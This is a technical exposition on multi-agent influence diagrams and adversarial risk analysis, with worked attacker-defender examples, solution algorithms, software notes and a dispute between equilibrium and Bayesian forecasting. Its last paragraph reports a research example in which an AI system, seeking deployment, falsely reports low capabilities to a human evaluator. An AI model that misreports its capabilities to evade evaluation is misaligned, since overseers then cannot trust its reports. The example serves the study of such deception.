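The best replies in this table form a cycle. If the defender responds, the attacker stays away. If the attacker stays away, the defender stops paying for responses. The attacker then attacks, and the defender goes back to responding.

Solving one node at a time still gives an answer, but the wrong one. Suppose the analyst assumes a 50% chance of attack and solves Respond first. Responding has an expected payoff of −70 and holding back has −80, so the rule is to respond. The attacker's best reply is to stay away, so the defender loses 30 every time by responding when there is no attack. The defender would avoid that loss by holding back, so this is not an equilibrium.

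### The equilibrium in probabilities

Only one pair of strategies is stable, and in it both sides randomise. Each side's probabilities must leave the other side indifferent between its options, because a player who strictly preferred one option would always choose it.

If the defender responds with probability r, the attacker expects −20r + 60(1 − r) = 60 − 80r from attacking and 0 from staying away. The two payoffs are equal at r = 0.75. If the attacker attacks with probability p, the defender expects −30 − 80p from responding and −160p from holding back. These are equal at p = 0.375. At these probabilities, the defender expects −160 × 0.375 = −60 and the attacker expects 0.

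Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The attack probability is the cost of a response divided by the loss it prevents, or 30/80. If the response cost fell to 16, the attacker would attack with probability 0.2 and the defender's value would rise to −32, but the defender would still respond three times in four. If success became worth 240 to the attacker instead of 200, the attack probability would not change, but the defender would have to respond about 96% of the time to keep it there. If success were worth more than 250, the attacker would profit even if the defender always responded, so it would attack every time, and the defender would do better to harden the asset.

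The attack probability of 0.375 can represent either the share of periods in which an attack comes or the defender's uncertainty about an attacker whose reasons it cannot observe, so neither side needs to choose its move at random.

The defender is not guaranteed −60, however. The attacker is indifferent, so it would lose nothing by attacking every time, and the defender would then get 0.75 × (−110) + 0.25 × (−160) = −122.5. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium strategy would protect the defender against this.

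If the asset is hardened, neither side needs to randomise. An attack loses money whatever the defender does, so the attacker stays away, the defender holds back, and the defender's value is −100. The defender should therefore leave the asset soft, which gives it a value of −60. Its value was 0 when it could see the attack, so not seeing the attack lowers its value by 60.

### An alarm the attacker knows about

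The example now includes the alarm that sounds in 90% of attacks and 10% of quiet periods. The attacker knows these rates but not whether the alarm has sounded.

The attacker still breaks even when an attack meets a response with probability 0.75. The defender can achieve this by ignoring silence and responding to 5/6 of alarms, since 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. To randomise after an alarm, the defender must be indifferent there, which requires a 0.375 chance that the alarm is genuine. An attack probability of 1/16 gives exactly that:

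(1/16 × 0.9) / (1/16 × 0.9 + 15/16 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375

Because the defender is indifferent after an alarm, its value is the same as if it never responded, −160/16 = −10. The alarm raises the defender's value from −60 to −10, a gain of 50, compared with only 15 when the attack rate was fixed at 0.375.

The defender's whole gain from the alarm comes from deterring attacks. At the new attack rate of 1/16, the information in the alarm is worth nothing to the defender, because a defender without an alarm would hold back and also get −10. Attacks fall because the alarm reduces unnecessary responses enough to make a frequent response to attacks believable. To meet three attacks in four, a defender without an alarm must also respond in three quiet periods in four, while a defender with one responds in only one quiet period in twelve.

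An alarm can also make the defender worse off. Suppose it detects only 70% of attacks, again with 10% false alarms. Responding to every alarm now meets 70% of attacks, which is too few to deter the attacker, so the defender must also sometimes respond when there is no alarm. But the absence of an alarm is evidence that there is no attack, so the defender will respond without one only if attacks are common.

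| Alarm | Attack probability | Response to an alarm | Response to silence | Defender's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | – | 3/4 of all periods | −60 |
| 70% detection, 10% false alarms | 0.643 | always | 1/6 | −81.4 |
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms | 0.0625 | 5/6 | never | −10 |
| perfect | 0 | always | never | 0 |

If the attacker did not know about the 70% alarm and kept attacking with probability 0.375, the alarm would leave the defender about 11 better off. Once the attacker knows about it, the alarm leaves the defender 21 worse off. Free information never hurts a single decision-maker, but it hurts the defender here because the attacker adjusts to what the defender will know.

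The defender's value jumps from about −85 just below 75% detection to about −12 just above it, because 75% is the response rate at which an attack stops being worthwhile. An analyst who is unsure whether a detector catches 70% or 80% of attacks should not average the two and report one value.

### A secret the attacker tries to read

The same method solves a version with no response, in which the asset is worth 300 or 100 with equal probability and only the defender knows which. In this version, Harden and Attack form the cycle.

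The attacker is indifferent about attacking soft assets when one in seven valuable assets is soft, so the defender hardens 6/7 of the valuable assets and none of the cheap ones. Hardening a valuable asset gives its owner a payoff of −100, while leaving it soft gives an expected payoff of −240 times the probability of attack. The owner is indifferent when these are equal, so the attacker attacks soft assets with probability 5/12.

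The defender's expected payoff is −100 for a valuable asset and about −33 for a cheap one, or −67 on average. If the attacker could see the asset's value, the defender would harden valuable assets and leave cheap ones soft, the attacker would attack neither, and the average would be −50. Secrecy hurts this defender because an attacker who can't tell the two kinds apart sometimes attacks cheap assets it would otherwise leave alone.

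### Solving one group of decisions at a time

In both cases the cycle contains only two decisions. Koller and Milch's algorithm confines the difficult work to groups of decisions like these and uses backward induction between the groups.

1. Draw the relevance graph and group the decisions into strongly connected components. Two decisions belong to the same component if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other decisions. A decision that is on no cycle is a component by itself.
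2. Order the components so that none relies on an earlier one. This is always possible, because arrows between components cannot form a cycle.
3. Give every decision a starting rule that puts some probability on every option. This is called a fully mixed profile.
4. Take the last component. Turn every decision outside it into a chance node with its current rule, and find a Nash equilibrium of the small game that remains.
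5. Replace the starting rules in that component with the equilibrium rules. Then do the same for the component before it, and continue to the first.

If every component contains one decision, step 4 only has to find one player's best rule, and the procedure is ordinary backward induction.

With the 90% alarm, the running example has two components, {Attack, Respond} and {Harden}. Suppose the starting rule hardens the asset half the time. The analyst turns Harden into a chance node with that probability and solves the game between Attack and Respond. The solution gives the probabilities of 1/16 and 5/6 for a soft asset, and no attack and no response for a hardened one. The analyst then turns Attack and Respond into chance nodes with these rules. Harden is the only decision left, and the choice is between −10 and −100.

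The fully mixed start is important. If the analyst had started with "always harden", a soft asset would have had probability zero while the solver worked on Attack and Respond. Any rules for a soft asset would then count as part of an equilibrium, including "always attack" and "never respond". With those two rules, the solver would compare −160 for leaving the asset soft with −100 for hardening it, and the analyst would advise hardening, which leaves the defender 90 worse off than necessary.

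If a component has several equilibria, a solver can return any one of them. Each may lead to a different solution for the components that come before it, so an analyst who wants all the solutions has to solve those earlier components for each equilibrium.

### Why the result is a Nash equilibrium

Koller and Milch prove that the algorithm produces a Nash equilibrium if every player has perfect recall. The proof has three steps.

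When the analyst solves a component, the resulting rules form an equilibrium of that component's game, so no player can gain by changing one or more of its own rules there.

When the analyst later replaces the starting rules in earlier components, the same choices remain best in each situation because the solved component does not rely on those rules. The starting rules were fully mixed, so the equilibrium already had to be best in every situation that any earlier rules could produce. A player with several decisions in the component can check them from last to first, because perfect recall ensures that its later decisions do not rely on its own earlier ones.

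Suppose a player changes its rules in several components at once. By the previous step, restoring the original rules in the last changed component in the order cannot lower the player's expected utility. Repeating this for the remaining changed components, from last to first, restores the whole original strategy without lowering expected utility at any point, so the combined change cannot have raised it.

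The proof printed in 2001 relies on Lemma 5, which is flawed, but the theorem still holds because the starting strategies are fully mixed. Players without perfect recall need other methods, which a later section covers.

### The road test

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on a version of the road example in which owners build from north to south, and each sees only their own land and the two buildings immediately to the north. An owner's utility also depends on what the neighbours across the road and to the south will build.

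An owner can see the buildings to the north but has to predict the choices of the neighbour across the road, who decides at the same time, and the neighbour to the south, who decides later. Each pair of facing plots therefore forms a component, and the algorithm solves the pairs from south to north.

With three types of land and three types of building, the game tree for four owners has 6,561 end points. Standard methods at the time used a matrix with an entry for every combination of the players' complete plans. Koller and Milch give its size as about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries for four owners. Their own formula gives 3⁶⁰, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸, but either matrix is far too large for any computer to handle. Their algorithm solved the problem for 34 owners in about 1 hour and 21 minutes without building the full game tree, which would have 3⁶⁸ end points. It splits the problem into 17 components, each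 involving only two decisions, the two owners' land and the two buildings to the north, so each component's tree has 3⁶ = 729 end points.

This saving depends on the components staying small. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) tests its algorithms on diagrams whose relevance graphs form a single component, including a different version of the road problem. Grouping the decisions doesn't help there, so the method uses the finer structure inside the component to speed up the search for an equilibrium.

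### Subgames of a diagram

Components can also be used to define subgames in a diagram. Hammond and colleagues start with a set of nodes that includes every node on a directed path between any two of its members. For each decision in the set, the set must also include every node whose rule or probability table could affect the best choice there, according to the dummy-parent test. Each assignment of values to the outside nodes that feed into the set gives a separate subgame. A strategy profile is subgame perfect in the diagram if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

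These subgames may not appear in a game tree. Hammond and colleagues draw a diagram with four proper subgames (subgames smaller than the whole game), none of which appears in the corresponding tree. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) gives a similar example with three. A subgame of a diagram also need not include everything that happens afterwards. If an early decision does not rely on a later one, the analyst can solve the early decision without the later one.

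The difference can change the advice. Suppose, in the version where the defender sees only whether there was a breach and can then recover half of what the attacker took, that recovery costs 130 instead of 30. Suppose also that the attacker has two equally good ways in, which the defender cannot tell apart. If the defender threatens to recover after any breach and the attacker believes it, the attacker expects 0.8 × 100 − 100 = −20 and stays away, so the defender gets 0 with a soft asset.

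The defender's threat to recover after a breach is not credible, because recovering gives −230 and doing nothing gives −200. But in the game tree, the nodes after the two kinds of breach share an information set, so no subgame starts there, and an equilibrium that relies on the threat still counts as subgame perfect. In the influence diagram, the breach alone determines the loss, so the Respond decision is its own subgame and that equilibrium is ruled out. The attacker will attack a soft asset, so the defender should harden it, for a payoff of −100.

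As Hammond and colleagues prove, every subgame perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also one of the tree, but the reverse need not hold.

Subgame perfection also reduces the number of equilibria to consider. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk and colleagues describe a deterrer that is strong or weak with equal probability and sends an explicit or a vague warning. The adversary sees both the strength and the warning. It loses 1,000 by attacking a strong deterrer and gains 1 by attacking a weak one. The game has eight Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In all eight the adversary attacks only a weak deterrer, but in four of them it would attack a strong one if it had sent the other warning, and subgame perfection rules those four out.

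### An application that depends on one arrow

Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, use subgame perfect equilibria to compare government measures against a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure. The defender chooses one of five measures or none, and the attacker then decides whether to attack. They drew the costs, damages and probabilities for 1,000 scenarios from distributions based on the literature and the judgement of seven analysts.

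| Defender's measure in equilibrium | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence with allies | 697 | 15 |
| Restricting market access | 110 | 0 |
| Improving cyber resilience across society | 98 | 1 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 76 | 3 |
| Public deterrent messages, or no measure | 0 | 0 |

The defender deterred the attack in 981 of the 1,000 scenarios, usually by choosing the cheapest sufficient measure. When the researchers instead treated the attacker as a chance node with estimated attack probabilities, restricting market access was most often the best measure.

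The high score for sharing intelligence depends on the arrow from the measure to the attack, meaning the attacker sees the measure before deciding. Yet the paper's appendix describes intelligence sharing as something the defender does not directly communicate to the adversary. If the attacker cannot see it, the two decisions may form a cycle like the one above. A defender that expects to deter an attack by sharing intelligence could save the cost by not sharing it, and the attacker would take this into account. The equilibrium might then involve randomising and more attacks than the table shows.

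### Mistakes and the trembling hand

Inside a component, an equilibrium can still contain a bad rule for a situation that never arises. Suppose the alarm sounds in 90% of attacks and never by mistake, and a response costs 90. The defender's rule is to respond to any alarm. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 60 = −12, so it stays away. The alarm never sounds, and the defender gets 0.

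After an alarm, though, the defender would get −170 by responding and −160 by holding back. Subgame perfection does not rule out this bluff, because Attack and Respond belong to the same component and the analyst cannot treat the response as a separate subgame.

Trembling-hand perfection requires strategies to remain best replies when players occasionally make mistakes. The analyst forces every player to choose every option with at least some small probability, finds a Nash equilibrium of this altered game, and lets the forced probabilities shrink to zero. A strategy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such a sequence of equilibria. In the example, even a tiny chance of a mistaken attack means that the alarm sometimes sounds, and the defender's best reply is then to hold back. The bluff fails and the attacker would attack a soft asset, so the defender should harden it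 for a payoff of −100.

Trembling-hand perfection does not always select the equilibrium that players prefer. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which two governments each decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other. Attacking is never worse for a government than not attacking, and it is better if the other side attacks. In one equilibrium both governments attack, and in the other neither does. Only the first is trembling-hand perfect, because even a small chance that the other side will attack by mistake makes attacking the better choice.

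### Software

The standard program for finding the equilibria of small games is Gambit, a free package in development since the mid-1980s. It works on game trees and matrices, not on influence diagrams. Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) introduced PyCID, a Python library that draws the relevance graph, finds the components and subgames, and converts an influence diagram into a tree for Gambit to solve.

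PyCID implements Hammond and colleagues' version of the component algorithm, which originally searched only for subgame perfect equilibria without randomising. It finds all of these because it keeps every tied option, but the example with an unseen attack has none. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*, a later release added randomised equilibria for any number of players. An analyst modelling a hidden move should therefore avoid the "enumpure" setting, which looks only for fixed choices.

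PyCID has had little recent maintenance. Its last release, 0.8.2, dates from September 2023, and the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page still listed it as current in December 2026. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, found no new code or issue activity in the 90 days before August 2025. The open reports in its *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests* include a failed installation and a diagram with perfect recall for which PyCID does not compute a Nash equilibrium.

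Gambit, by contrast, is changing quickly. The Gambit Project's *Gambit Documentation* (2026) covers version 16.6.0, from March, but the project's *Install* page lists 17.0.0-beta.1, from 8 September, as the current release. The new version adds another equilibrium solver and a check of whether a given player has perfect recall, the condition in Koller and Milch's theorem. It also removes many of the Python objects that older programs use to refer to players, actions and information sets. PyCID's code predates this change and will probably not work with version 17, so its users would need an older version of Gambit's Python package. They could instead find the components by hand and enter each one in Gambit as a small game, which is practical for diagrams with only a few decisions.

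## Predicting the attacker when its aims are unknown

The equilibrium calculations so far assume that the defender knows what a successful attack is worth to the attacker. In practice the defender has to guess this value, and the attacker has good reason to hide it. In adversarial risk analysis (ARA), the defender describes its uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs with probability distributions. It draws many possible attackers from those distributions, finds the best attack for each, and uses the frequency of each attack as its forecast probability. It then solves its own half of the diagram as an ordinary decision problem, with Attack as a chance node.

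### From possible attackers to a forecast

In a problem with one defence d and one attack a, the best attack depends on the attacker's utilities and on the chances of success as the attacker sees them. The defender knows neither, so it treats both as random quantities, U_A and P_A. The attacker's expected utility is then random too:

Ψ_A(d, a) = Σ_s U_A(a, s) × P_A(s | d, a)

The forecast is the probability that each attack turns out to be the best one:

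p_D(a | d) = Pr[a maximises Ψ_A(d, ·)]

The defender averages its own expected utility ψ_D(d, a) over this forecast and picks the defence with the highest result:

ψ_D(d) = Σ_a p_D(a | d) × ψ_D(d, a)

A computer usually estimates the forecast by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one set of utilities and probabilities for the attacker, finds the best attack against each defence, and repeats this thousands of times. It then counts how often each attack was best against each defence.

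Rios and Rios Insua object to an earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, which made the probability of each attack proportional to the attacker's expected utility from it. They argue that a rational attacker would always choose its best option, and that the uncertainty lies in the defender's knowledge rather than in the attacker's choice.

### An attacker with an unknown gain

In the running example without the response, an attack still costs the attacker 100, but the defender now knows only that success is worth between 100 and 700 to the attacker, with every value equally likely.

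| | Soft asset | Hardened asset |
|---|---|---|
| Gain above which an attack pays | 100 / 0.8 = 125 | 100 / 0.2 = 500 |
| Probability of attack | 575/600 ≈ 0.958 | 200/600 = 1/3 |
| Defender's expected utility after an attack | −160 | −140 |
| Defender's utility without an attack | 0 | −100 |
| Defender's value | −153.3 | −113.3 |

The defender should harden the asset. An analyst who assumed the attacker would gain the average of 400 would give the same advice, because that attacker would expect 220 from attacking a soft asset and −20 from attacking a hardened one. But the analyst would wrongly expect hardening to stop every attack. A third of the possible attackers would still attack.

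Suppose hardening costs 145. With the average gain, hardening gives −145 and leaving the asset soft gives −160, so the analyst recommends hardening. With the full distribution, hardening gives −145 − 40/3 = −158.3 and leaving the asset soft gives −153.3, so the defender should not harden. The two calculations lead to different decisions at any hardening cost between 140 and 160.

Predicting the attack from the attacker's average gain is misleading because the attacker knows its actual gain and acts on it. The analyst has to find the best attack for each possible gain and then average the results.

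The calculation also shows that the decision depends on the chance that the attacker's gain exceeds 500. If almost every attacker would attack a soft asset, hardening at a cost of 145 is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 21%. An expert can judge this more easily than the whole distribution of gains.

A distribution also lets the defender learn from an attack it did not expect. If an attacker strikes a hardened asset and has not made a mistake, its gain must be above 500. If the same attacker returns, the defender can expect an attack whether or not it hardens the asset. Hardening at the original cost of 100 is then worth −140, and leaving the asset soft is worth −160.

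### What the attacker expects of the response

When the defender can respond after the attack, the attacker's choice depends on the response it expects. In Rios and Rios Insua's version, the defender sees the outcome s and then chooses a response d₂, so the attacker's random expected utility is

Ψ_A(d₁, a) = Σ_s P_A(s | d₁, a) × Σ_d₂ P_A(d₂ | d₁, a, s) × U_A(a, s, d₂)

The term P_A(d₂ | d₁, a, s) is the probability the attacker gives to each response, as the defender estimates it. It need not match what the defender plans to do. The frequencies of the best attacks give p_D(a | d₁) as before, and the defender solves its own problem in four steps:

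d₂*(d₁, s) = the response that maximises u_D(d₁, s, d₂)

ψ_D(d₁, a) = Σ_s p_D(s | d₁, a) × u_D(d₁, s, d₂*(d₁, s))

ψ_D(d₁) = Σ_a p_D(a | d₁) × ψ_D(d₁, a)

d₁* = the first defence that maximises ψ_D(d₁)

Only the third step uses the forecast. In the running example, the defender responds to the attack before it succeeds or fails, so the attacker averages over the response first and then over the outcome.

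Suppose the attacker's gain is still uniform between 100 and 700, and the attacker thinks the defender will respond to an attack on a soft asset with probability ρ. It attacks if its gain is above 100 / (0.8 − 0.4ρ). The defender will in fact respond, because responding gives it −110 and not responding gives it −160.

| Attacker's belief about the response | Probability of attack on a soft asset | Value of leaving it soft |
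|---|---|---|
| expects none (ρ = 0) | 0.958 | −105.4 |
| ρ unknown, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.878 | −96.6 |
| certain of one (ρ = 1) | 0.75 | −82.5 |

If the attacker expects no response on a hardened asset, hardening is still worth −113.3, so the defender should leave the asset soft in all three cases. The attacker's belief would matter if hardening cost 80, because hardening would then be worth −93.3, better than the values in the first two rows but worse than the value in the third.

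### When the defender's backward induction is best overall

Once the defender has its forecast, its expected utility in the running example is

EU(δ) = Σ δ₁(d₁) × p_D(a | d₁) × δ₂(r | d₁, a) × ψ_D(d₁, a, r)

The forecast may depend on moves that the attacker sees, such as hardening, but it must not change with the decision rules δ₁ and δ₂. The attacker can then be treated as a chance event, so the earlier proof for one decision-maker applies. If the defender also has perfect recall, backward induction finds the plan with the highest expected utility among all plans, given the forecast.

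The attacker's expectation of the defender's response does not violate this condition, because it is part of the forecast and stays the same whichever rule the defender considers. A defender that thinks the attacker will predict its response correctly can solve for that response first and then set ρ = 1. The condition fails if the attacker would learn of a change in the rule and react to it, which a later section covers.

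The condition also removes the cycle that arises when the defender cannot see the attack. Attack is now a chance node with a known probability, so the defender can solve Respond and then Harden. The difficulty is now in forecasting that probability, because the attacker's best choice still depends on what it expects the defender to do.

### Guessing what the attacker guesses

When the attacker cannot see the defence, the defender has to estimate what defence the attacker expects before it can forecast the attack. This leads to a regress, because the attacker's expectation depends in turn on what it thinks the defender expects. Rios and Rios Insua stop the regress where the defender has no more information to add, using a distribution that expresses ignorance.

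In the example of undercover marshals, the probability of a hijacking attempt is 0.75. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces terrorists who can analyse the defender's problem, and a 20% chance that it faces a less sophisticated group.

1. For the sophisticated group, the defender has no idea what attack probability they imagine it to be using. It draws this number uniformly between 0 and 1, solves its own problem as the group might see it, and repeats this 10,000 times. The results give the group's estimate of the chance that marshals are on board.
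2. It then draws the group's utilities and success probabilities and finds the group's best choice. The group attempts a hijacking in 84% of draws.
3. For the other group, it skips the nested model and assumes a belief of around 0.75 that marshals are on board. This group attempts a hijacking in 39% of draws.
4. The combined forecast is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

Rios and Rios Insua add that the analyst should check whether the recommendation depends on the distribution that ends the sequence. If it does, the defender needs better intelligence. With the utilities in this example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31. The forecasts for both groups exceed that figure, so a fairly large error would not change the advice.

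Level-k thinking is a related idea from game theory. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

The advice can depend on the assumed depth of reasoning. Suppose the asset is soft, the defender cannot see the attack, success is worth 200 to the attacker, and both sides know this. Suppose also that a level-0 player chooses each option half the time.

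| Defender's level | What it predicts | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the attacker attacks half the time | respond |
| 2 | the attacker attacks, expecting a response half the time | respond |
| 3 | the attacker stays away, expecting a response | hold back |
| 4 | the attacker stays away, expecting a response | hold back |
| 5 | the attacker attacks, expecting no response | respond |

The advice keeps changing after every second level. But if the gain is uniformly distributed between 100 and 700, the probability of attack is between 0.75 and 0.958 whatever the attacker expects. Responding is better whenever this probability is above 0.375, so the defender should respond at every level, and the analyst can ignore the regress in cases like this.

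The defender may also be unsure how the attacker reasons. Banks and colleagues call this concept uncertainty. They distinguish it from uncertainty about the outcome once both sides have moved, and from uncertainty about the attacker's utilities, probabilities and resources. Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016), in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, consider different kinds of opponents, including some that behave randomly.

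An analyst can combine several types of attacker in one forecast. Suppose the gain is known to be 200 and the attacker is equally likely to follow the equilibrium (attack probability 0.375), choose at random (0.5) or be a level-1 thinker (1). The forecast attack probability is the average, 0.625, so the expected payoff is −80 from responding and −100 from holding back.

Besides its own utilities and probabilities, the defender has to make different estimates for each kind of opponent, which Banks and colleagues list as follows.

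| Assumed attacker | What the defender has to assess |
|---|---|
| does not think strategically | the probability of each attack, from records or experts |
| replies to a guess about the defender | the attacker's utilities, its probabilities and its guess |
| seeks a Nash equilibrium | the attacker's utilities and probabilities, and the defender's as the attacker sees them |
| works out its guess by solving the defender's problem | all of these, and the attack forecast that the attacker thinks the defender is using |

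### Computing the forecast

Monte Carlo simulation is accurate enough for small problems. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the 1/3 attack probability is about 0.005, and an error of that size changes the value of hardening by only 0.2. The simulation takes more computation when the attacker's beliefs must also be simulated. For their problem with two sites and a secret allocation, Rios and Rios Insua simulated 5,000 possible attackers and 5,000 defender moves for each, or 25 million moves in all.

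That problem also has two peaks. The best move is a 15% shift to Site 2, but there is a lower peak at a 15% shift the other way, where the chance that the attack fails is about 0.53. A search that improves the plan in small steps could stop at the lower peak.

González-Ortega and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm for larger diagrams that alternates between simulating the attacker's decisions and optimising the defender's, and they illustrate it with the protection of critical infrastructure. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* also aims to find one algorithm for a broad range of these problems, starting from a two-person sequential model.

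Wang and Neil replace simulation with a hybrid Bayesian network, which can contain both discrete and continuous variables. The software divides each continuous variable into intervals and refines them during the calculation. Wang and Neil argue that Monte Carlo simulation becomes hard in long sequences of moves, and that a network can take in new evidence, such as an attack that has just occurred, and update the later decisions.

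Their procedure does not produce the forecast described above. It calculates the attacker's expected utility and assigns probability 1 to the best attack, or splits it equally among tied attacks. If the attacker's gain were an unobserved node, the procedure would average over it before choosing the attack, the calculation that led to the wrong advice when hardening cost 145. To get the ARA forecast, the analyst has to draw an information arc from Gain to Attack, since the attacker knows its own gain, and solve Attack separately for each value of Gain.

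Their result for the website example also needs care. They find that the company should buy 5 gigabits per second of protection for £3,600, that the competitor will attack on all 30 days, and that the company's utility will be −3,605, which implies that the attacks cost the company only £5. In the model, the competitor gains exactly what the company loses and pays £792 for each day of attack, so it would do better not to attack at all.

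Augmented probability simulation combines the simulation and the search for the best choice. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) applies it to problems where one side moves after the other. Instead of estimating the value of each defence separately, the computer draws defences, attacks and outcomes together from an artificial distribution:

π(d, a, s) ∝ u_D(d, s) × p_D(s | d, a) × p_D(a | d)

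Summing this distribution over all attacks and outcomes gives each defence a probability proportional to its expected utility, so the most probable defence is the best one. The utilities must be positive, which the analyst can ensure by adding a constant.

In the problem with the unknown gain, adding 350 to every utility gives expected utilities of 196.7 for a soft asset and 236.7 for a hardened one, so about 55% of the draws are "harden". When hardening costs 145, the expected utilities are 196.7 and 191.7, and only 50.6% of the draws are "leave". Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 24,000 independent draws. A standard remedy is to draw several attacks and outcomes for each defence and multiply their utilities. With 50 attack-outcome pairs per defence, about 78% of the draws are "leave".

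The method is more useful when the defender has a continuous range of options and cannot evaluate each one. Camacho and colleagues use it for both the attacker's and the defender's problems. To draw one attack from the forecast, they draw one possible attacker, run the simulation on that attacker's problem, and take the attack that comes up most often. A second simulation then finds the defence.

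They prove that the estimate converges to the best defence if the utilities are positive and continuous, the sets of options are closed and bounded, the outcome probabilities are positive and vary continuously with the choices, and the simulation can propose every option. In their two-stage example, two simulations replace the six node removals of Shachter's algorithm. The defender in this example learns nothing between the stages, so it could choose both defences at the start and do equally well.

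Camacho and colleagues consider only a level-2 defender, who faces one attacker that maximises its expected utility on the assumption that the defender is non-strategic. They demonstrate the method on a disinformation war and have published their code.

### The dispute with equilibrium analysis

Banks and colleagues list eight objections to equilibrium analysis and concede that none is decisive. Their main objection, which Rios and Rios Insua also make, is to common knowledge, the assumption that each side knows the other's utilities and probabilities.

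Game theorists can handle unknown aims with Harsanyi's theory of incomplete information, in which each player has a private type that determines its utilities and beliefs. The players all know the same probability distribution over types, called the common prior. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each type of each player plays a best response to the other players' strategies.

Banks and colleagues show that this equilibrium and ARA give the same answer when the attacker sees the only defence before it moves. The attacker does not need to predict the defender's actions, so only the defender's distribution over types matters. A game theorist who gave the attacker's gain the same distribution, uniform between 100 and 700, would also get −153.3 and −113.3. The reversal at a hardening cost of 145 is therefore an argument against using a single estimate, not against game theory. The same is true of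 Banks and colleagues' claim that ARA solutions are more robust than Nash equilibria, since they attribute the difference to the point estimates.

The two methods can differ when the attacker has to predict the defender. If the defender cannot see an attack on a soft asset, an equilibrium requires the attacker's expectation of the defender's response to be correct. In equilibrium, with the gain between 100 and 700, the defender always responds, the attack probability is 0.75 and the defender's value is −90. Under ARA with an unknown ρ, the probability is 0.878 and the value is −100.2. The advice is the same, but ARA allows the attacker's expectation to be wrong.

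Another objection, that game theory is too pessimistic because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible, is fair only for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the running example, an attack on a hardened asset would hurt the defender, but the equilibrium attacker does not attack because attacking would not benefit it.

Critics of the Bayesian approach, including Harsanyi, object that it is hard to justify any particular probability for an opponent's action. Supporters of adversarial risk analysis (ARA) answer that it replaces one hard question with several easier ones. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds that in a simultaneous game with n players, ARA requires n − 1 distributions and Bayesian game theory requires n(n − 1). With one defender and one attacker, ARA therefore requires one distribution and Bayesian game theory requires two. The count excludes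 nested beliefs, which can require several more.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, breaks the prediction into easier questions about the attacker's costs, its benefit from success, its attitude to risk and its estimate of the chance of success. The attacker's utility is 0 for a failed attack, 1 for a successful one and u for not attacking, so it attacks if its estimate of the chance of success is above u. With one set of plausible distributions, the probability of attack is 0.92 without a defence and 0.43 with one.

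They also claim that the resulting probabilities are more precise than direct judgements. In their comparison, the variance for an undefended target is about 0.056 for direct judgement and 0.000022 for ARA. But these variances are not comparable, because the first measures the spread of judgements that an expert might give and the second measures the sampling error of a simulation with 10,000 draws from one fixed set of inputs. For an attack probability of 2/3, that error is (2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000 ≈ 0.000022. A larger simulation would shrink it without adding any information about the attacker. A fair test would compare the forecasts of several experts who each supply their own inputs.

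A defender that maximises expected utility against a forecast has no reason to randomise unless two options tie, so an attacker that faces it repeatedly may learn to predict the defender's choices.

Suppose the attacker's gain is uniform between 100 and 300, the asset is soft and the defender cannot see the attack. If the defender does not know what response the attacker expects, it forecasts an attack probability of 0.63 and always responds. Once the attacker expects this, it attacks with probability 0.25. At that rate the defender's expected payoff is −40 if it holds back and −50 if it responds, so a defender that updates its forecast will stop responding. Once the attacker notices, it attacks with probability 0.875, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −140.

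At equilibrium, the defender responds with probability 8/9 and the attacker attacks with probability 0.375, and neither would gain by changing its rule after learning the other's. Equilibrium analysis therefore suits cases where the two sides meet often and observe each other well. In a single encounter with a stranger, the attacker's expectations may be wrong, so a forecast that allows for error is easier to justify.

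### Players who disagree about the game

The attacker may also be wrong about which game it is playing. For example, it may not know that the defender can respond. A multi-agent influence diagram cannot represent this, because all the players share one diagram.

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) connects several diagrams in a network, where each diagram is a mental model that one player may use or may attribute to another. In the paper's baseball example, one manager decides whether to steal a base while the other decides whether to call for a pitch that makes stealing harder. Each believes the other will follow public expert advice with probability 0.7 and otherwise play a best response. The models refer to each other in a cycle, since each manager's best response depends on the other's.

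Gal and Pfeffer also separate a player's best strategy from what the player actually does, so the network can represent someone who knows the best choice but makes a different one. They prove that these networks can represent the same situations as Bayesian games, although the Bayesian game may be exponentially larger. A program based on such a network beat the top entries from a rock-paper-scissors competition for computer programs.

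*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption of a common prior. Its model is a set of diagrams, and each diagram gives every player a probability distribution over the set. A player can therefore be certain of the wrong diagram, and can also be wrong about what the other players believe.

In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The human knows the capabilities and will deploy only an honest system. The system wants to be deployed, but it believes the human is looking for dangerous capabilities and can see only its report. It therefore always reports low capabilities. If its capabilities are high, the human knows the report is false and does not deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system believes it is playing.

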